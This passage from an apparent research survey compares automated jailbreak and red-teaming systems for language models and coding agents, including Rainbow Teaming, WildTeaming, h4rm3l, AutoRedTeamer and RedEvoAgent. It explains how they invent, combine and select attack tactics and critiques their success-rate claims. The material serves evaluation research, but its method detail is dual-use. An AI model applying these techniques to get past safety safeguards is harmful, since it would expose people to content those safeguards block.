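On 50 requests with 40 queries each, RedAgent succeeded on 100% against GPT-4, 92% against Llama 2 7B and 74% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PAIR reached 74%, 46% and 38%. Xu and colleagues checked the results by hand. RedAgent's 92% against Llama 2 7B is far above AutoDAN-Turbo's 34.3%, but the requests and the judging differed, so the gap is weak evidence of which system is better.

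RedAgent's more useful contribution here is an experiment on the memory itself, run against GPT-3.5:

| Entries allowed in long-term memory | Attack success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 52% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 76% | 3.6 |
| 25 | 92% | 4.7 |
| 50 | 72% | 3.5 |

The RedAgent paper directly compares its system with and without stored experience, which the AutoDAN-Turbo paper does not do. Going from 0 to 25 entries brought a large gain of 32 points. If Xu and colleagues used the same 50 requests, the drop from 25 entries to 50 amounts to ten requests. They attribute the drop to redundant text that the planner could not process well. RedAgent pastes every entry into the planner's prompt, a problem that AutoDAN-Turbo's retrieval avoids. GPT-3.5 was also poor at using long inputs, so the best memory size for a current model is probably larger.

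Removing the request and category tags, which identify relevant experience, left the success rate at 92% but raised the average number of queries from 4.7 to 9.

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists MemoAttack, JailbreakSkill and RedEvoAgent among recent systems that organise attack knowledge as reusable skills or memory. It contrasts them with its own system, which evolves executable attack procedures.

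### Repetition, and STAR's answer to it

A system that reuses whatever worked will tend to repeat itself. RedAgent had 45 tactics available, but a single tactic accounted for 58.7% of its successes against GPT-4 and 37.2% against Gemini Pro.

*STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu and Li) argues that methods such as AutoDAN-Turbo suffer from "strategy collapse", in which they over-exploit tactics that score well and leave others undiscovered, so developers end up defending against a few familiar patterns. To address this, STAR separates inventing tactics from writing prompts.

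To invent tactics, the STAR team first had a language model write 100 of them, with 100 paraphrases of each. For each tactic they then trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activations so that it tends to describe that tactic. Principal component analysis reduces the resulting vectors to the main directions $c_i$ in which they vary. A new tactic comes from a random mixture of these directions:

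$$v_{\text{new}} = \mu + \sum_i w_i c_i, \quad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda_i)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector and $\lambda_i$ is the variation along direction $c_i$. The team added each new vector to the model's activations and asked it for a tactic, collecting 500 tactics this way. This step requires access to the internals of STAR's own model, Qwen3 4B, but not to the target's.

A second copy of Qwen3 4B writes the prompts. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on 150 requests, rewarding prompts that drew fuller answers from Llama 2 7B. AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker has no such training and relies only on instructions.

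STAR's team tested both systems on 100 other requests:

| Target | STAR | AutoDAN-Turbo | GPTFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 45% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 70% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 65% | 86% |

GPTFuzz, an older method that mutates human-written jailbreak templates, beat AutoDAN-Turbo on five of the seven targets in the full comparison. AutoDAN-Turbo beat GPTFuzz on all seven on StrongREJECT, a different benchmark that grades how harmful the answers are.

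The comparison does not show AutoDAN-Turbo at its best. The STAR team took AutoDAN-Turbo's five most effective tactics and wrote one prompt from each for every request. This procedure omits repeated attempts and the lookup of tactics based on the target's answer, the two features that distinguish AutoDAN-Turbo from a fixed list. The AutoRedTeamer team also tested AutoDAN-Turbo, under its own conditions.

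STAR's tactics were more varied than AutoDAN-Turbo's on every measure the team used. The average distance between the embeddings of two tactics was 0.513 for STAR and 0.315 for AutoDAN-Turbo, and STAR's 500 tactics fell into about 198 clusters, compared with 84 for AutoDAN-Turbo. The differences on the other measures were very small. Asking for 500 tactics puts AutoDAN-Turbo at a disadvantage, since its own paper reports libraries of no more than 86 tactics when the summarizer avoids duplicates.

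Did variety make the attacks more successful? The team changed the number of starting tactics and measured both:

| Starting tactics | Average distance between new tactics | Success against Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.178 | 76% |
| 50 | 0.367 | 79% |
| 100 | 0.497 | 77% |

Variety nearly tripled, but success did not change. Training the prompt writer with reinforcement learning did raise success. Without that training, the same model reached 30% from instructions alone and 41% with examples of successful prompts. STAR's lead over AutoDAN-Turbo therefore probably comes from the trained writer, which has little to do with strategy collapse. The training needs many calls to the target and the judge, but afterwards each prompt takes only two calls to STAR's own models.

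Variety is useful even though the success rate was flat, because a developer who wants to repair a model needs to know how many separate weaknesses a red team has found. ASR doesn't measure this, since it counts only one success per request. The researchers also fed STAR's tactics into GPTFuzz's mutation procedure, which repeatedly changes a tactic to make it succeed more often. This raised the success rate but reduced variety, as the theory of strategy collapse predicts.

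## Combining known tactics

Rainbow Teaming, WildTeaming and h4rm3l, all from 2024, look for new attacks by combining tactics that people have already devised. They differ in where the tactics come from and in how much the target's answers affect the next attempt.

| System | Source of tactics | How it combines them | Use of the target's answers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Ten styles that its designers chose | Pairs each style with each of ten kinds of harm | Keeps a new prompt if it draws a more harmful answer than the old one | A grid of 100 prompts |
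| WildTeaming | 5,688 clusters from real conversations | Draws several at random for each request | Only to tell whether an attack worked | Several different prompts per request |
| h4rm3l | Text transformations written as code, plus 22 example attacks | Chains them in an order that a language model proposes | Scores each chain and reuses good ones as examples | Chains that apply to any request |

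### Rainbow Teaming's grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) treats red teaming as a quality-diversity search. This kind of search looks for many good solutions that differ in ways its designers specify beforehand, rather than for a single best solution. Rainbow Teaming builds on MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm that sorts solutions into a grid and keeps the best one found so far for each cell.

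In the safety experiments, the rows of the grid are ten risk categories, such as fraud or cybercrime, and the columns are ten tactics. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. Here is a smaller grid with invented scores:

| | Tactic A | Tactic B | Tactic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk category 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Risk category 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Each score is the probability, according to Llama Guard, that the target's answer to that cell's prompt is unsafe. One step of the search works like this:

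1. The system picks a parent prompt at random, say the one for category 1 and tactic A.
2. It picks a cell to improve, favouring low scores. The likeliest choice here is category 2 with tactic C.
3. A mutator model rewrites the parent twice, first to fit category 2 and then to apply tactic C. The system discards the result if it is too similar to the parent.
4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. If the new answer is more harmful, the new prompt replaces the old one.

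A prompt that works in one cell can therefore become the starting point for another. To test whether this helps, Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones, using Llama 2 7B as the target. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates than the full system.

Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before creating the prompt. The original algorithm, MAP-Elites, creates a solution first and then works out which cell it belongs in, according to the pseudocode in *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later method of the same type as Rainbow Teaming. Skipping that check avoids classifier errors, but a cell's label then records what the system told the mutator to do, and the finished prompt may rely on a different tactic.

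### What a full grid measures

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B that GPT-4 rated as unsafe, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates are percentages of grid cells, while most ASRs are percentages of test requests. Rainbow Teaming writes the request as well as the framing, so it can fill a cell with whichever request in that category the target is least likely to refuse.

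Rainbow Teaming succeeded much less often when the researchers supplied the requests. They generated ten prompts for each of 100 JailbreakBench requests and sampled four answers to each prompt. It succeeded on 7 requests according to JailbreakBench's own judge and on 41 according to Llama Guard. With the same model writing its prompts, PAIR succeeded on 1 and 11 requests respectively, despite having twice as many prompts. Rainbow Teaming was clearly better than PAIR, but its 92% success rate is weak evidence of how it would do on a request that someone else chose. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that it is less likely to produce a prompt for a specific behaviour.

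Removing the filter that rejects near-copies of the parent raised success against Llama 2 7B from 92% to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU, a measure of how much wording the prompts share, from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was reusing a few effective prompts in many cells, so a full grid can contain far fewer than 100 separate attacks. The filter reduces this repetition but cannot rule it out, because it compares each prompt only with its parent.

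Another experiment replaced the judge's comparisons with Llama Guard's score. Success went up when measured by Llama Guard but down when measured by GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. The search also nearly stopped replacing prompts once they reached the maximum score, whereas with comparisons it can always look for a more harmful answer.

The prompts often worked on models other than the one they were developed against. By Llama Guard's count, 82% of the prompts developed against Llama 3 8B succeeded on Mistral 7B and 66% on GPT-4o, but only 1% of those developed against Mistral succeeded on Llama 2 7B. A red team that wants reusable prompts should probably start with the most resistant model it can test. The researchers also tried a simple defence, giving Llama 2 7B standing instructions that stressed safety, and success fell from 92% to 51% by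 GPT-4's count.

A run takes a lot of computation. Each step makes seven batched model calls (two to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge). The paper mentions batch sizes of both 16 and 32 for its safety experiments, so filling a grid of 100 would take about 224,000 or 448,000 individual calls. People also have to choose the categories and write examples for each tactic. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that a future version could discover them automatically.

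### Tactics from real conversations

WildTeaming draws on a much larger set of tactics, which it extracts from chat logs. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities, used logs from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Both are collections of conversations between chatbots and members of the public, who had not been asked to test the models.

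The team began with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They sent each user's prompt to Tulu 2 7B, an open model with light safety training, and kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer according to Llama Guard. This was meant to remove requests that made no attempt to get around a refusal. They read about 200 of the remaining prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. They then used GPT-4 to label the tactics in the whole set and define any new ones. Finally, they converted the definitions to embeddings and clustered similar ones.

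| Source | Prompts | Tactics found | Clusters | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 43,220 | 2,526 | 5.5 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 62,218 | 3,903 | 6.9 |
| Both chat logs | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| DAN, a set of jailbreak templates | 666 | 4,378 | 510 | 6.6 |
| PAIR's attacks | 400 | 1,854 | 162 | 4.6 |
| TAP's attacks | 398 | 1,861 | 149 | 4.7 |

The paper concludes that real users' prompts, drawn from chat logs, contain the richest set of tactics. These prompts have by far the most clusters, but they are also by far the largest sample. They yielded 0.34 clusters per prompt, against 0.41 for PAIR and 0.77 for the templates. These rates understate the relative variety of the chat logs, because new tactics become rarer as a collection grows. A proper comparison would use samples of the same size.

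The number of clusters may also overstate the number of distinct tactics. GPT-4 wrote its own definition for each tactic it labeled as new, and two definitions of the same idea can differ enough to fall into separate clusters.

### Drawing several tactics at random

WildTeaming draws a few tactics at random and has an attacker model, usually the open model Mixtral 8x7B, rewrite a request using all of them. Its developers drew two to seven tactics at a time when they used the same method to produce safety-training data. One classifier rejects rewrites that stray from the original request, another rejects those that no longer ask for anything risky, and the system replaces the rejected rewrites. There are about 31 billion ways to choose just three of the 5,688 tactic clusters, so the system won't run out of combinations.

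The team tested WildTeaming on 159 HarmBench requests, with HarmBench's own judge. Besides the usual ASR, they measured how reliably each method could find several different attacks on the same request. Let $\mathrm{ASR}^{@i}_{30}$ be the share of requests for which a method finds at least $i$ different successful attacks in 30 attempts, where two attacks count as different if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. The variety score averages this over one to five attacks:

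$$\mathrm{ASR}^{\times 5}_{30} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ASR}^{@i}_{30}$$

A method that always finds exactly one attack scores 20%. AutoDAN, an earlier method that evolves human-written prompts, scored between 19.4% and 20.0%.

| Target | ASR, WildTeaming | ASR, PAIR | Variety score, WildTeaming | Variety score, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 93.1% | 94.3% | 88.1% | 59.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.0% | 95.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
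| Mixtral 8x7B | 98.1% | 97.5% | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 78.6% | 60.1% | 44.9% |

WildTeaming and PAIR are about equally good at finding one attack, but WildTeaming is much better at finding several. This is partly because PAIR refines a prompt until it works, which tends to produce similar prompts, while WildTeaming starts each attempt with a new set of tactics.

WildTeaming's results on the other measures of variety are less impressive. Across all successful attacks, the average similarity was about 0.53 for both WildTeaming and PAIR, so WildTeaming's advantage is in the variety of attacks it offers for each request. Its successful attacks contained between 39 and 61 clusters of tactics, depending on the target, which is roughly twice PAIR's 26 to 30 but only about 1% of the 5,688 available. The count may be low because it comes from a small sample of attacks, because many clusters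 are near-duplicates, or because a tactic is hard to recognise once the attacker model has blended it with several others.

The ablations used Vicuna 7B and HarmBench's validation requests. Adding the two classifiers left the ASR at 95.1% but reduced the average number of queries per success from 3.64 to 2.46. The main experiments included one fixed tactic in every combination because PAIR's instructions mention it. Without that tactic, the variety score fell from 86.8% to 80.5%, still far above PAIR's 56.1%. None of these experiments changed the collection of tactics. Running the same attacker with only the 35 hand-defined tactics would show how much the thousands of others contribute.

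WildTeaming picks its tactics at random regardless of how the target responded to earlier attempts, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo and RedAgent learn from theirs. This matters little against weak models, where most combinations work. Against GPT-4, a successful attack took 8.6 queries on average, three times as many as against Vicuna.

### h4rm3l's chains of transformations

*H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) represents tactics as code in a small formal language, embedded in Python, whose programs transform text. The building blocks, called primitives, are functions that take a text and return a changed one. Some rearrange or encode characters, some insert the text into a template, and some have another language model rewrite it.

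If $g$ and $f$ are primitives and $x$ is a request, then $f(g(x))$ is the attack that applies $g$ to $x$ and then $f$ to the result. The order can matter. Suppose $g$ puts text into capitals and $f$ adds "please" at the front. Given "open the window", $f(g(x))$ produces "please OPEN THE WINDOW", while $g(f(x))$ produces "PLEASE OPEN THE WINDOW".

A program of this kind is independent of any particular request, so researchers can measure how well it works across many of them:

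$$\mathrm{ASR}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{I}}\; H\big(x, LM(p(x))\big)$$

Here $p$ is the program, $\mathcal{I}$ the distribution of test requests, $LM$ the target, and $H$ the judge's verdict of 1 or 0. This measure is stricter than the ASR of PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo, because those systems can search for a new prompt for every request.

In each round of the search for good programs, a language model receives the list of primitives and 15 example programs, then proposes 20 new programs. The system tries each valid proposal on five requests from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests. Any program that scores above the average of the current examples joins the examples and may appear in later rounds.

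### Choosing examples by their offspring

Choosing which 15 programs to show the model is a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options of uncertain value and must balance using those that have done well against trying others. Doumbouya and colleagues compared three rules. The first chooses examples at random, the second favours programs with a high success rate, and the third favours programs whose offspring have a high success rate. A program's offspring are the proposals the model wrote when that program was among its examples. All three rules choose whole programs, so h4rm3l does not keep a score for each primitive.

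Under the offspring rule, the system draws each program's chance of selection from a Beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1:

$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}\Big(1+\sum_i s_i,\;\; 1+\sum_i (1-s_i)\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate of offspring $i$. The mean of the distribution is the first number divided by the sum of both. A new program has no offspring, so it starts at $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, with a mean of 0.5 and all values equally likely.

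Suppose program A is an example in a round that yields four valid proposals, with success rates of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The successes add up to 2.8 and the failures to 1.2, so A's distribution becomes $\mathrm{Beta}(3.8, 2.2)$, with a mean of 0.63. Program B is an example in a different round, where the proposals score 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Its distribution becomes $\mathrm{Beta}(1.8, 4.2)$, with a mean of 0.30. In the next round, the number drawn from A's distribution will usually, but not always, be higher than the one drawn from B's. A program's own success rate doesn't affect these updates, so a weak program can stay in use if it leads to strong ones.

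All 15 examples in a round receive the same update, although the model may have borrowed from only one or two of them. This difficulty in assigning credit may be why the simpler rule, which favours programs by their own success rate, did better. In a test against GPT-4o, both bandit rules beat random choice, but the simpler rule was the most efficient. By the tenth round, the 20 best programs found with it averaged more than 80%.

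The researchers therefore used the simpler rule for all other targets. It also draws from a Beta distribution, with a mean equal to the program's own success rate $s$ and a variance of $s(1-s)/(\lambda t+1)$, where $t$ is the round and $\lambda$ is a constant. Because the variance shrinks each round, the search tries many kinds of program early on and later concentrates on the best. RedDarwin uses the offspring rule to choose pairs of attacks to combine, and credit shared between two parents should be more informative than credit shared among 15.

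### h4rm3l's results

The search produced 15,891 new programs, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. Doumbouya and colleagues then ran the ten highest-scoring programs for each target, along with the 22 example attacks, on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Target | Best success rate | Lead over the best existing attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 50 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 32 points |
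| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 42 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 46 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 44% | 42 points |

The two Claude results are probably too low. Anthropic noticed the harmful content and added safety filters to the researchers' account before this test.

The scores from the search are too high because five requests are too few to measure a program accurately. A program that works half the time will succeed on all five about once in 32 tries, and a search over hundreds of programs will select many that were merely lucky. Against Llama 3 8B, the 20 best programs averaged more than 80% during the search, but the best of the ten retested programs reached only 74% on the larger set.

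Using GPT-4 as the judge adds further uncertainty. The model both guided the search and counted the successes. Its verdicts matched the human consensus on 78% of a sample of 122 answers, and people said that 28% of the answers it marked as harmful were not.

Programs with more primitives tended to succeed more often. Combining tactics may make an attack stronger, but the search may also have produced its longer programs in later rounds, when it had better examples to copy. The best programs for one target seldom worked as well on another, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were vulnerable to programs developed against any of the six models.

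h4rm3l's original programs have aged. Ma and colleagues tested 47 published attacks on four newer models, released in 2025 and 2026, and h4rm3l did not make the top five, which means it scored at most 42%. After a coding agent had revised it, it averaged 75.5% on the same models and requests. On new requests, the revised version reached 98% against GPT-OSS 120B but only 30% against GPT-5.6 Luna and 28% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent was free to change how the attack worked, so these figures don't show how h4rm3l's own search would perform with current models.

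### Can h4rm3l create new primitives?

h4rm3l can write new transformations, but it cannot add them to its library. Two of its primitives are generic. One accepts any template text, and the other accepts the source code of any Python function that turns one text into another. The model that proposes programs can therefore write a transformation that no one put in the library, and it did so in practice. Some of the programs used three text encodings that were missing from the starting examples. All three were already well known, and Doumbouya and colleagues think that similar encodings in the examples prompted the model to use them.

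h4rm3l's list of primitives stays the same throughout the search. It saves each successful program whole, so a new function survives only if the model copies its code from an example. But AutoDAN-Turbo can retrieve any tactic in its library for a later request.

The researchers also gave the model only the two generic primitives, rewrote the starting examples to use them, and ran the search against GPT-4o again. After 80 rounds, the 20 best programs averaged less than 70%, a level that the full library had passed within ten rounds. The generic primitives can express everything the others can, so the restriction made good attacks harder to find without ruling any out. For the language model used in 2024, ready-made, named primitives were more useful than the freedom to write any function. Models have since become much better at writing code, so the gap may now be smaller.

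h4rm3l is a borderline case because its attacks are executable code, like those of EvoSynth and AutoRISE, but the code covers only part of the attack. A h4rm3l program turns a request into a prompt and then stops. It does not receive the target's answer, so it cannot react to a refusal, revise the prompt or continue the conversation. Those decisions belong to the surrounding search, which the researchers wrote once and left fixed. A generic primitive can run arbitrary code and call other models, so it could contain such logic in principle, but the search is set up to find better chains of transformations. Ma and colleagues classify it in a similar way. They group h4rm3l with Chimera, which also searches over combinations, and describe EvoSynth and Claudini separately as systems that evolve attack algorithms in code.

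## Selecting attacks from a toolbox

A toolbox holds complete, ready-to-run attack methods, and an agent chooses which to use on each request. These tools can be much larger than h4rm3l's primitives. AutoRedTeamer, which Zhou and colleagues released in March 2025, includes all of PAIR, with its attacker model and loop, as a single tool.

AutoRedTeamer works in two phases. The first builds the toolbox, and the second uses it to test a model.

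### Building the toolbox

The first phase begins with four attacks designed by people and the papers that describe them. It then adds more:

1. An agent searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year. It scores each paper on how novel the method is, how much it differs from the attacks already in the toolbox, and how well it reportedly works.
2. The agent writes proposals based on the highest-scoring papers. Some adapt a published attack to the black-box setting, and others combine ideas from several papers.
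3. A second agent implements each proposal as a Python class with the same interface as the existing tools.
4. The system tries the new attack on a sample of HarmBench requests. If it succeeds on fewer than 30%, the agent revises the code. An attack that passes enters the toolbox along with its success rate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code, and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, did the rest of the work.

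The 30% threshold is probably a rough filter. Zhou and colleagues count 82 language-model calls for this phase, which added eight attacks in the main experiments. If 82 is the total, each attack took about ten calls, so the system could have tested each one on only a few requests. Even with ten test requests, an attack with a true success rate of 15% would reach the threshold about 18% of the time.

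### Choosing with three memories

In the second phase, an agent chooses an attack for each request with the help of three memories. Here is an example with invented entries:

| Memory | What it stores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Earlier requests and the attacks used on them | On two similar requests, attack A followed by attack C succeeded |
| Attack statistics | Success rate, cost and number of uses for each attack | A succeeds 60% of the time, B 45% and C 20%; D has two uses so far |
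| Short-term | The attacks already applied to the current request | A, which the target refused |

The agent might choose C next, despite its low success rate, because C has worked after A on similar requests. Or it might choose D, because it is designed to try underused attacks as well as proven ones. A language model makes this choice and writes a justification, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo and h4rm3l choose with fixed formulas.

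Zhou and colleagues tested the value of memory with GPT-4o as the target:

| How the system chooses attacks | Attack success rate | Model calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with memory | 69% | 16 |
| Language model without memory | 43% | 24 |
| At random | 12% | 20 |

Random choice did surprisingly poorly, given that three of the four starting attacks succeeded on 37% to 53% of requests against GPT-4o when used alone. Badly chosen combinations must often spoil attacks that would otherwise have worked. Even the version without memory did worse than PAIR alone, which reached 53%. Much of the benefit of memory may therefore come from avoiding bad combinations. The experiment does not test the three memories separately.

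Once the agent had found a strong combination of attacks, choosing afresh for each request brought no visible gain against Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers took the ten most successful combinations from the memory of a run against this model and tested each one alone on HarmBench. The best, a fixed pair of attacks from the starting toolbox, succeeded on 83% of requests, compared with 82% for the whole system. The pair's score is slightly inflated because it is the highest of ten.

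Simpler methods can find a good fixed choice. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) treats attack selection as a bandit problem in which each option is an existing jailbreak, and in one scenario compares the attacker's results with those of the single best jailbreak in hindsight. It also considers algorithms that use an embedding of the request, so they can learn that different requests need different attacks. *MAJIC* (2025) keeps a table of how likely each tactic is to succeed after another has failed, and updates it during the attack.

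Choosing attacks for each request may help more when the target has a defence that blocks particular attacks. Three defences from 2023 and 2024 lowered AutoRedTeamer's success rate against Llama 3.1 70B from 82% to 74%, 54% and 39%, and PAIR's from 60% to 48%, 36% and 7%. The paper does not report how the fixed pair did against these defences.

### What the agent's own attacks add

Zhou and colleagues also ran AutoRedTeamer on Llama 3.1 70B with parts of the toolbox removed:

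| Attacks in the toolbox | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 82% |
| Only those the agent proposed | 78% |
| Only the human-designed ones | 75% |

The text accompanying these results gives 86% for the full toolbox. The main results and the tests with defences both give 82%, so 86% is probably a mistake.

The differences are modest. If this experiment used the same 240 requests as the main one, the full toolbox succeeded on about 17 more requests than the human-designed attacks and about 10 more than the agent's attacks. The toolboxes also differed in size, since there were only four human-designed attacks. Those four included the pair that reached 83% by itself, so the agent did worse choosing among them than a rule of always using that pair.

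Together, the agent's attacks reached a 78% success rate, which is more impressive given how weak they are individually. The paper lists separate rates for three of them, 48%, 42% and 31%, compared with 63% for the best human-designed attack. Combining tools or making repeated attempts can therefore compensate for weak attacks.

Zhou and colleagues overstate the agent's independence when they take the 78% as evidence that it can "independently discover effective strategies". The appendix lists 13 attacks the agent wrote, five more than the main text mentions, and describes only two as novel. Several of the others come directly from earlier papers, including Rainbow Teaming. What counts as a new attack is also disputed.

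### From risk categories to test requests

AutoRedTeamer can also start from the name of a risk category. One module breaks the category into components and generates situations in which each might arise, and another writes test requests for them. The system then attacks the target with these requests. A relevance check rejects versions that no longer fit the category.

The researchers tested AutoRedTeamer on all 314 of the most specific categories in AIR, a taxonomy based on government regulations and company policies. They compared the results with AIR-Bench, a fixed set of human-curated prompts covering the same categories, using AIR-Bench's judge. They left out attacks that disguise the text, such as encodings, so that the prompts would be readable and reusable. AutoRedTeamer's prompts had consistently higher success rates than AIR-Bench's when grouped into 43 broader categories. Against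 Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 90%, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench.

This gain reflects both the attacks and the choice of requests. AutoRedTeamer revises its prompts over repeated rounds and can replace a request that keeps failing with a new one modelled on those that succeeded, while AIR-Bench's prompts stay fixed. As with Rainbow Teaming's grid, AutoRedTeamer may have abandoned harder requests. A fairer test of the attacks would apply them to AIR-Bench's prompts.

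Finding one failure in each category is still useful to a developer who needs to check a long list of risks. Zhou and colleagues also claim that the generated requests are as diverse as human-curated ones. Their evidence is a plot of embeddings from three of the broader categories, which doesn't measure diversity numerically.

### Between tactics and programs

AutoRedTeamer is difficult to classify because, like EvoSynth and AutoRISE, it writes runnable code and proposes some attacks of its own. The main difference is that AutoRedTeamer writes its code, mostly from published ideas, in a separate first phase. When a target refuses a request in the second phase, the agent chooses another tool without changing the code.

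The first phase includes a short search over programs, since the agent revises code that scores below 30%. But the search ends as soon as an attack passes, so the agent has no incentive to improve a 35% attack to 60%. The code it writes also only turns one prompt into another. The researchers wrote the procedure that selects tools, judges answers and decides when to try again.

During an attack, AutoRedTeamer searches over combinations of known methods. Its first phase is more like an automated literature review that produces working code, which saves a red team from having to read and implement each new paper by hand.

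### Reusing whole attempts

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar design to code agents, which write and run code. An attack succeeds only if the harmful action takes place. In the largest test, with 810 cases, scripts check this in an isolated environment. This standard is stricter than HarmBench's, which does not require a program to run.

RedCodeAgent stores a full record of each successful attempt, including the tools it used and the target's replies. For a new case, it scores every record $m$:

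$$S(m) = \mathrm{sim}_{\text{scenario}}(m) + \mathrm{sim}_{\text{description}}(m) - \rho L_m$$

The first two terms measure how similar the old case is to the new one. $L_m$ is the number of steps the old attempt took, and $\rho$ is 0.02. A ten-step attempt loses 0.2 points and a three-step attempt loses 0.06, so the score favours quick successes. The agent receives the three highest-scoring records as examples.

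Removing this memory lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 61.2% against one code agent and from 77.8% to 68.0% against another. Loading 36 records of successful attacks beforehand did not improve the rate, apparently because the attacking agent soon collected enough of its own.

Guo and colleagues also compared RedCodeAgent with a fixed routine that sends the plain request and then tries four attacks in order, stopping at the first success. The routine succeeded on 68.6% of cases in an average of 150 seconds, and RedCodeAgent on 72.5% in 121 seconds. RedCodeAgent had one tool that the routine lacked, so its choice of attacks may not account for the whole difference. The plain request alone worked on about 55% of cases.

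Success rose from 65.7% with one tool to 72.5% with five, but showed no further gain with seven (71.8%) or eight (69.0%). What appears to be the same seven-tool version scored 69.6% in another experiment, so the small drops after five tools could be chance.

### RedEvoAgent's written guidance

In *RedEvoAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that whole records of past attacks make poor guidance because a similar case may need a different attack, a record of success does not show which tool made the attack work, and long records take up space in the attacker model's input. Their system replaces the records with one short document, called an attack skill, on which tools to use and when to switch. Only this document changes, while the attacker model, the target and the seven tools stay the same.

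The system first runs each tool alone on a set of training cases and ranks the tools by success. It also runs the attacker on the same cases without guidance and records the results. A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the ranking and the records in small batches and makes up to six edits to the document. The system accepts the new version only if it beats the current one on separate validation cases. After up to four rounds of revision, it tests the last accepted version on cases it has not used before.

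RedEvoAgent credits a successful attack only to the tool used immediately before the success. If it counted every tool in the successful records, it would recommend a tool that the attacker habitually tries first, even when a later tool produced the success. However, crediting only the last tool could undervalue the first one if the last works only on text that the first has already changed.

The targets were models running inside Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. On the benchmark ASB, the score is the share of cases where the target carried out the attacker's goal. On AgentHarm, it is the average share of a grader's checks that the target's behaviour met. FlipAttack was usually the strongest single tool.

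| Benchmark, model and agent | Plain request | FlipAttack alone | Attacker without document | Attacker with document | Tool calls per case, without and with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, MiniMax-M2.5, Claude Code | 72.5% | 91.8% | 77.5% | 93.2% | 3.0, 1.8 |
| ASB, MiniMax-M2.5, Codex | 63.2% | 81.1% | 80.8% | 92.8% | 2.7, 1.8 |
| ASB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code | 83.9% | 94.3% | 96.4% | 99.3% | 2.6, 0.9 |
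| ASB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Codex | 97.1% | 94.6% | 97.9% | 100% | 2.7, 0.8 |
| AgentHarm, MiniMax-M2.5, Claude Code | 9.2% | 18.6% | 15.4% | 20.8% | 3.9, 2.4 |
| AgentHarm, MiniMax-M2.5, Codex | 9.4% | 13.3% | 15.5% | 21.7% | 3.9, 2.3 |
| AgentHarm, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code | 47.7% | 67.9% | 34.3% | 74.3% | 3.0, 2.2 |
| AgentHarm, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Codex | 61.9% | 67.3% | 59.4% | 74.4% | 3.2, 2.6 |

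The document improved the score and reduced tool calls in every row. Without it, an attacker with seven tools sometimes did worse than the plain request, much as AutoRedTeamer did badly when it chose attacks at random. Generic human-written advice hardly helped on ASB and gave mixed results on AgentHarm, but nobody had adapted that advice to the targets.

The plain request already works in many ASB cases, so the high scores there are not evidence of a powerful jailbreak. They also can't be compared directly with AutoRedTeamer's scores, because the judging differs. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), judging the same answers differently changed which of two models looked more robust.

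The tool-call counts omit the runs needed to write the document. For MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code on ASB, the published procedure implies about 1,000 runs before a test on 280 cases: 560 to rank the tools, 240 to collect records and 200 for validation. As with AutoDAN-Turbo's library, this makes sense only if the red team will reuse the result. The document does seem reusable, since the version written for Claude Code reached 90.5% on Codex, compared with 92.8% for one written for Codex.

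### What the document contributes

In an ablation on the same target, removing the tool ranking lowered success from 93.2% to 76.9%, about the same as having no document. Removing the attack records lowered it to 85.0%, and removing the rule for assigning credit lowered it to 87.5%. The ranking is therefore essential here, but most of its benefit can be had by using FlipAttack alone, which reached 91.8%. The full system succeeded in four more of the 280 cases than that one tool. On Codex the advantage was 11.7 points, so knowing when to switch tools helps more against some targets.

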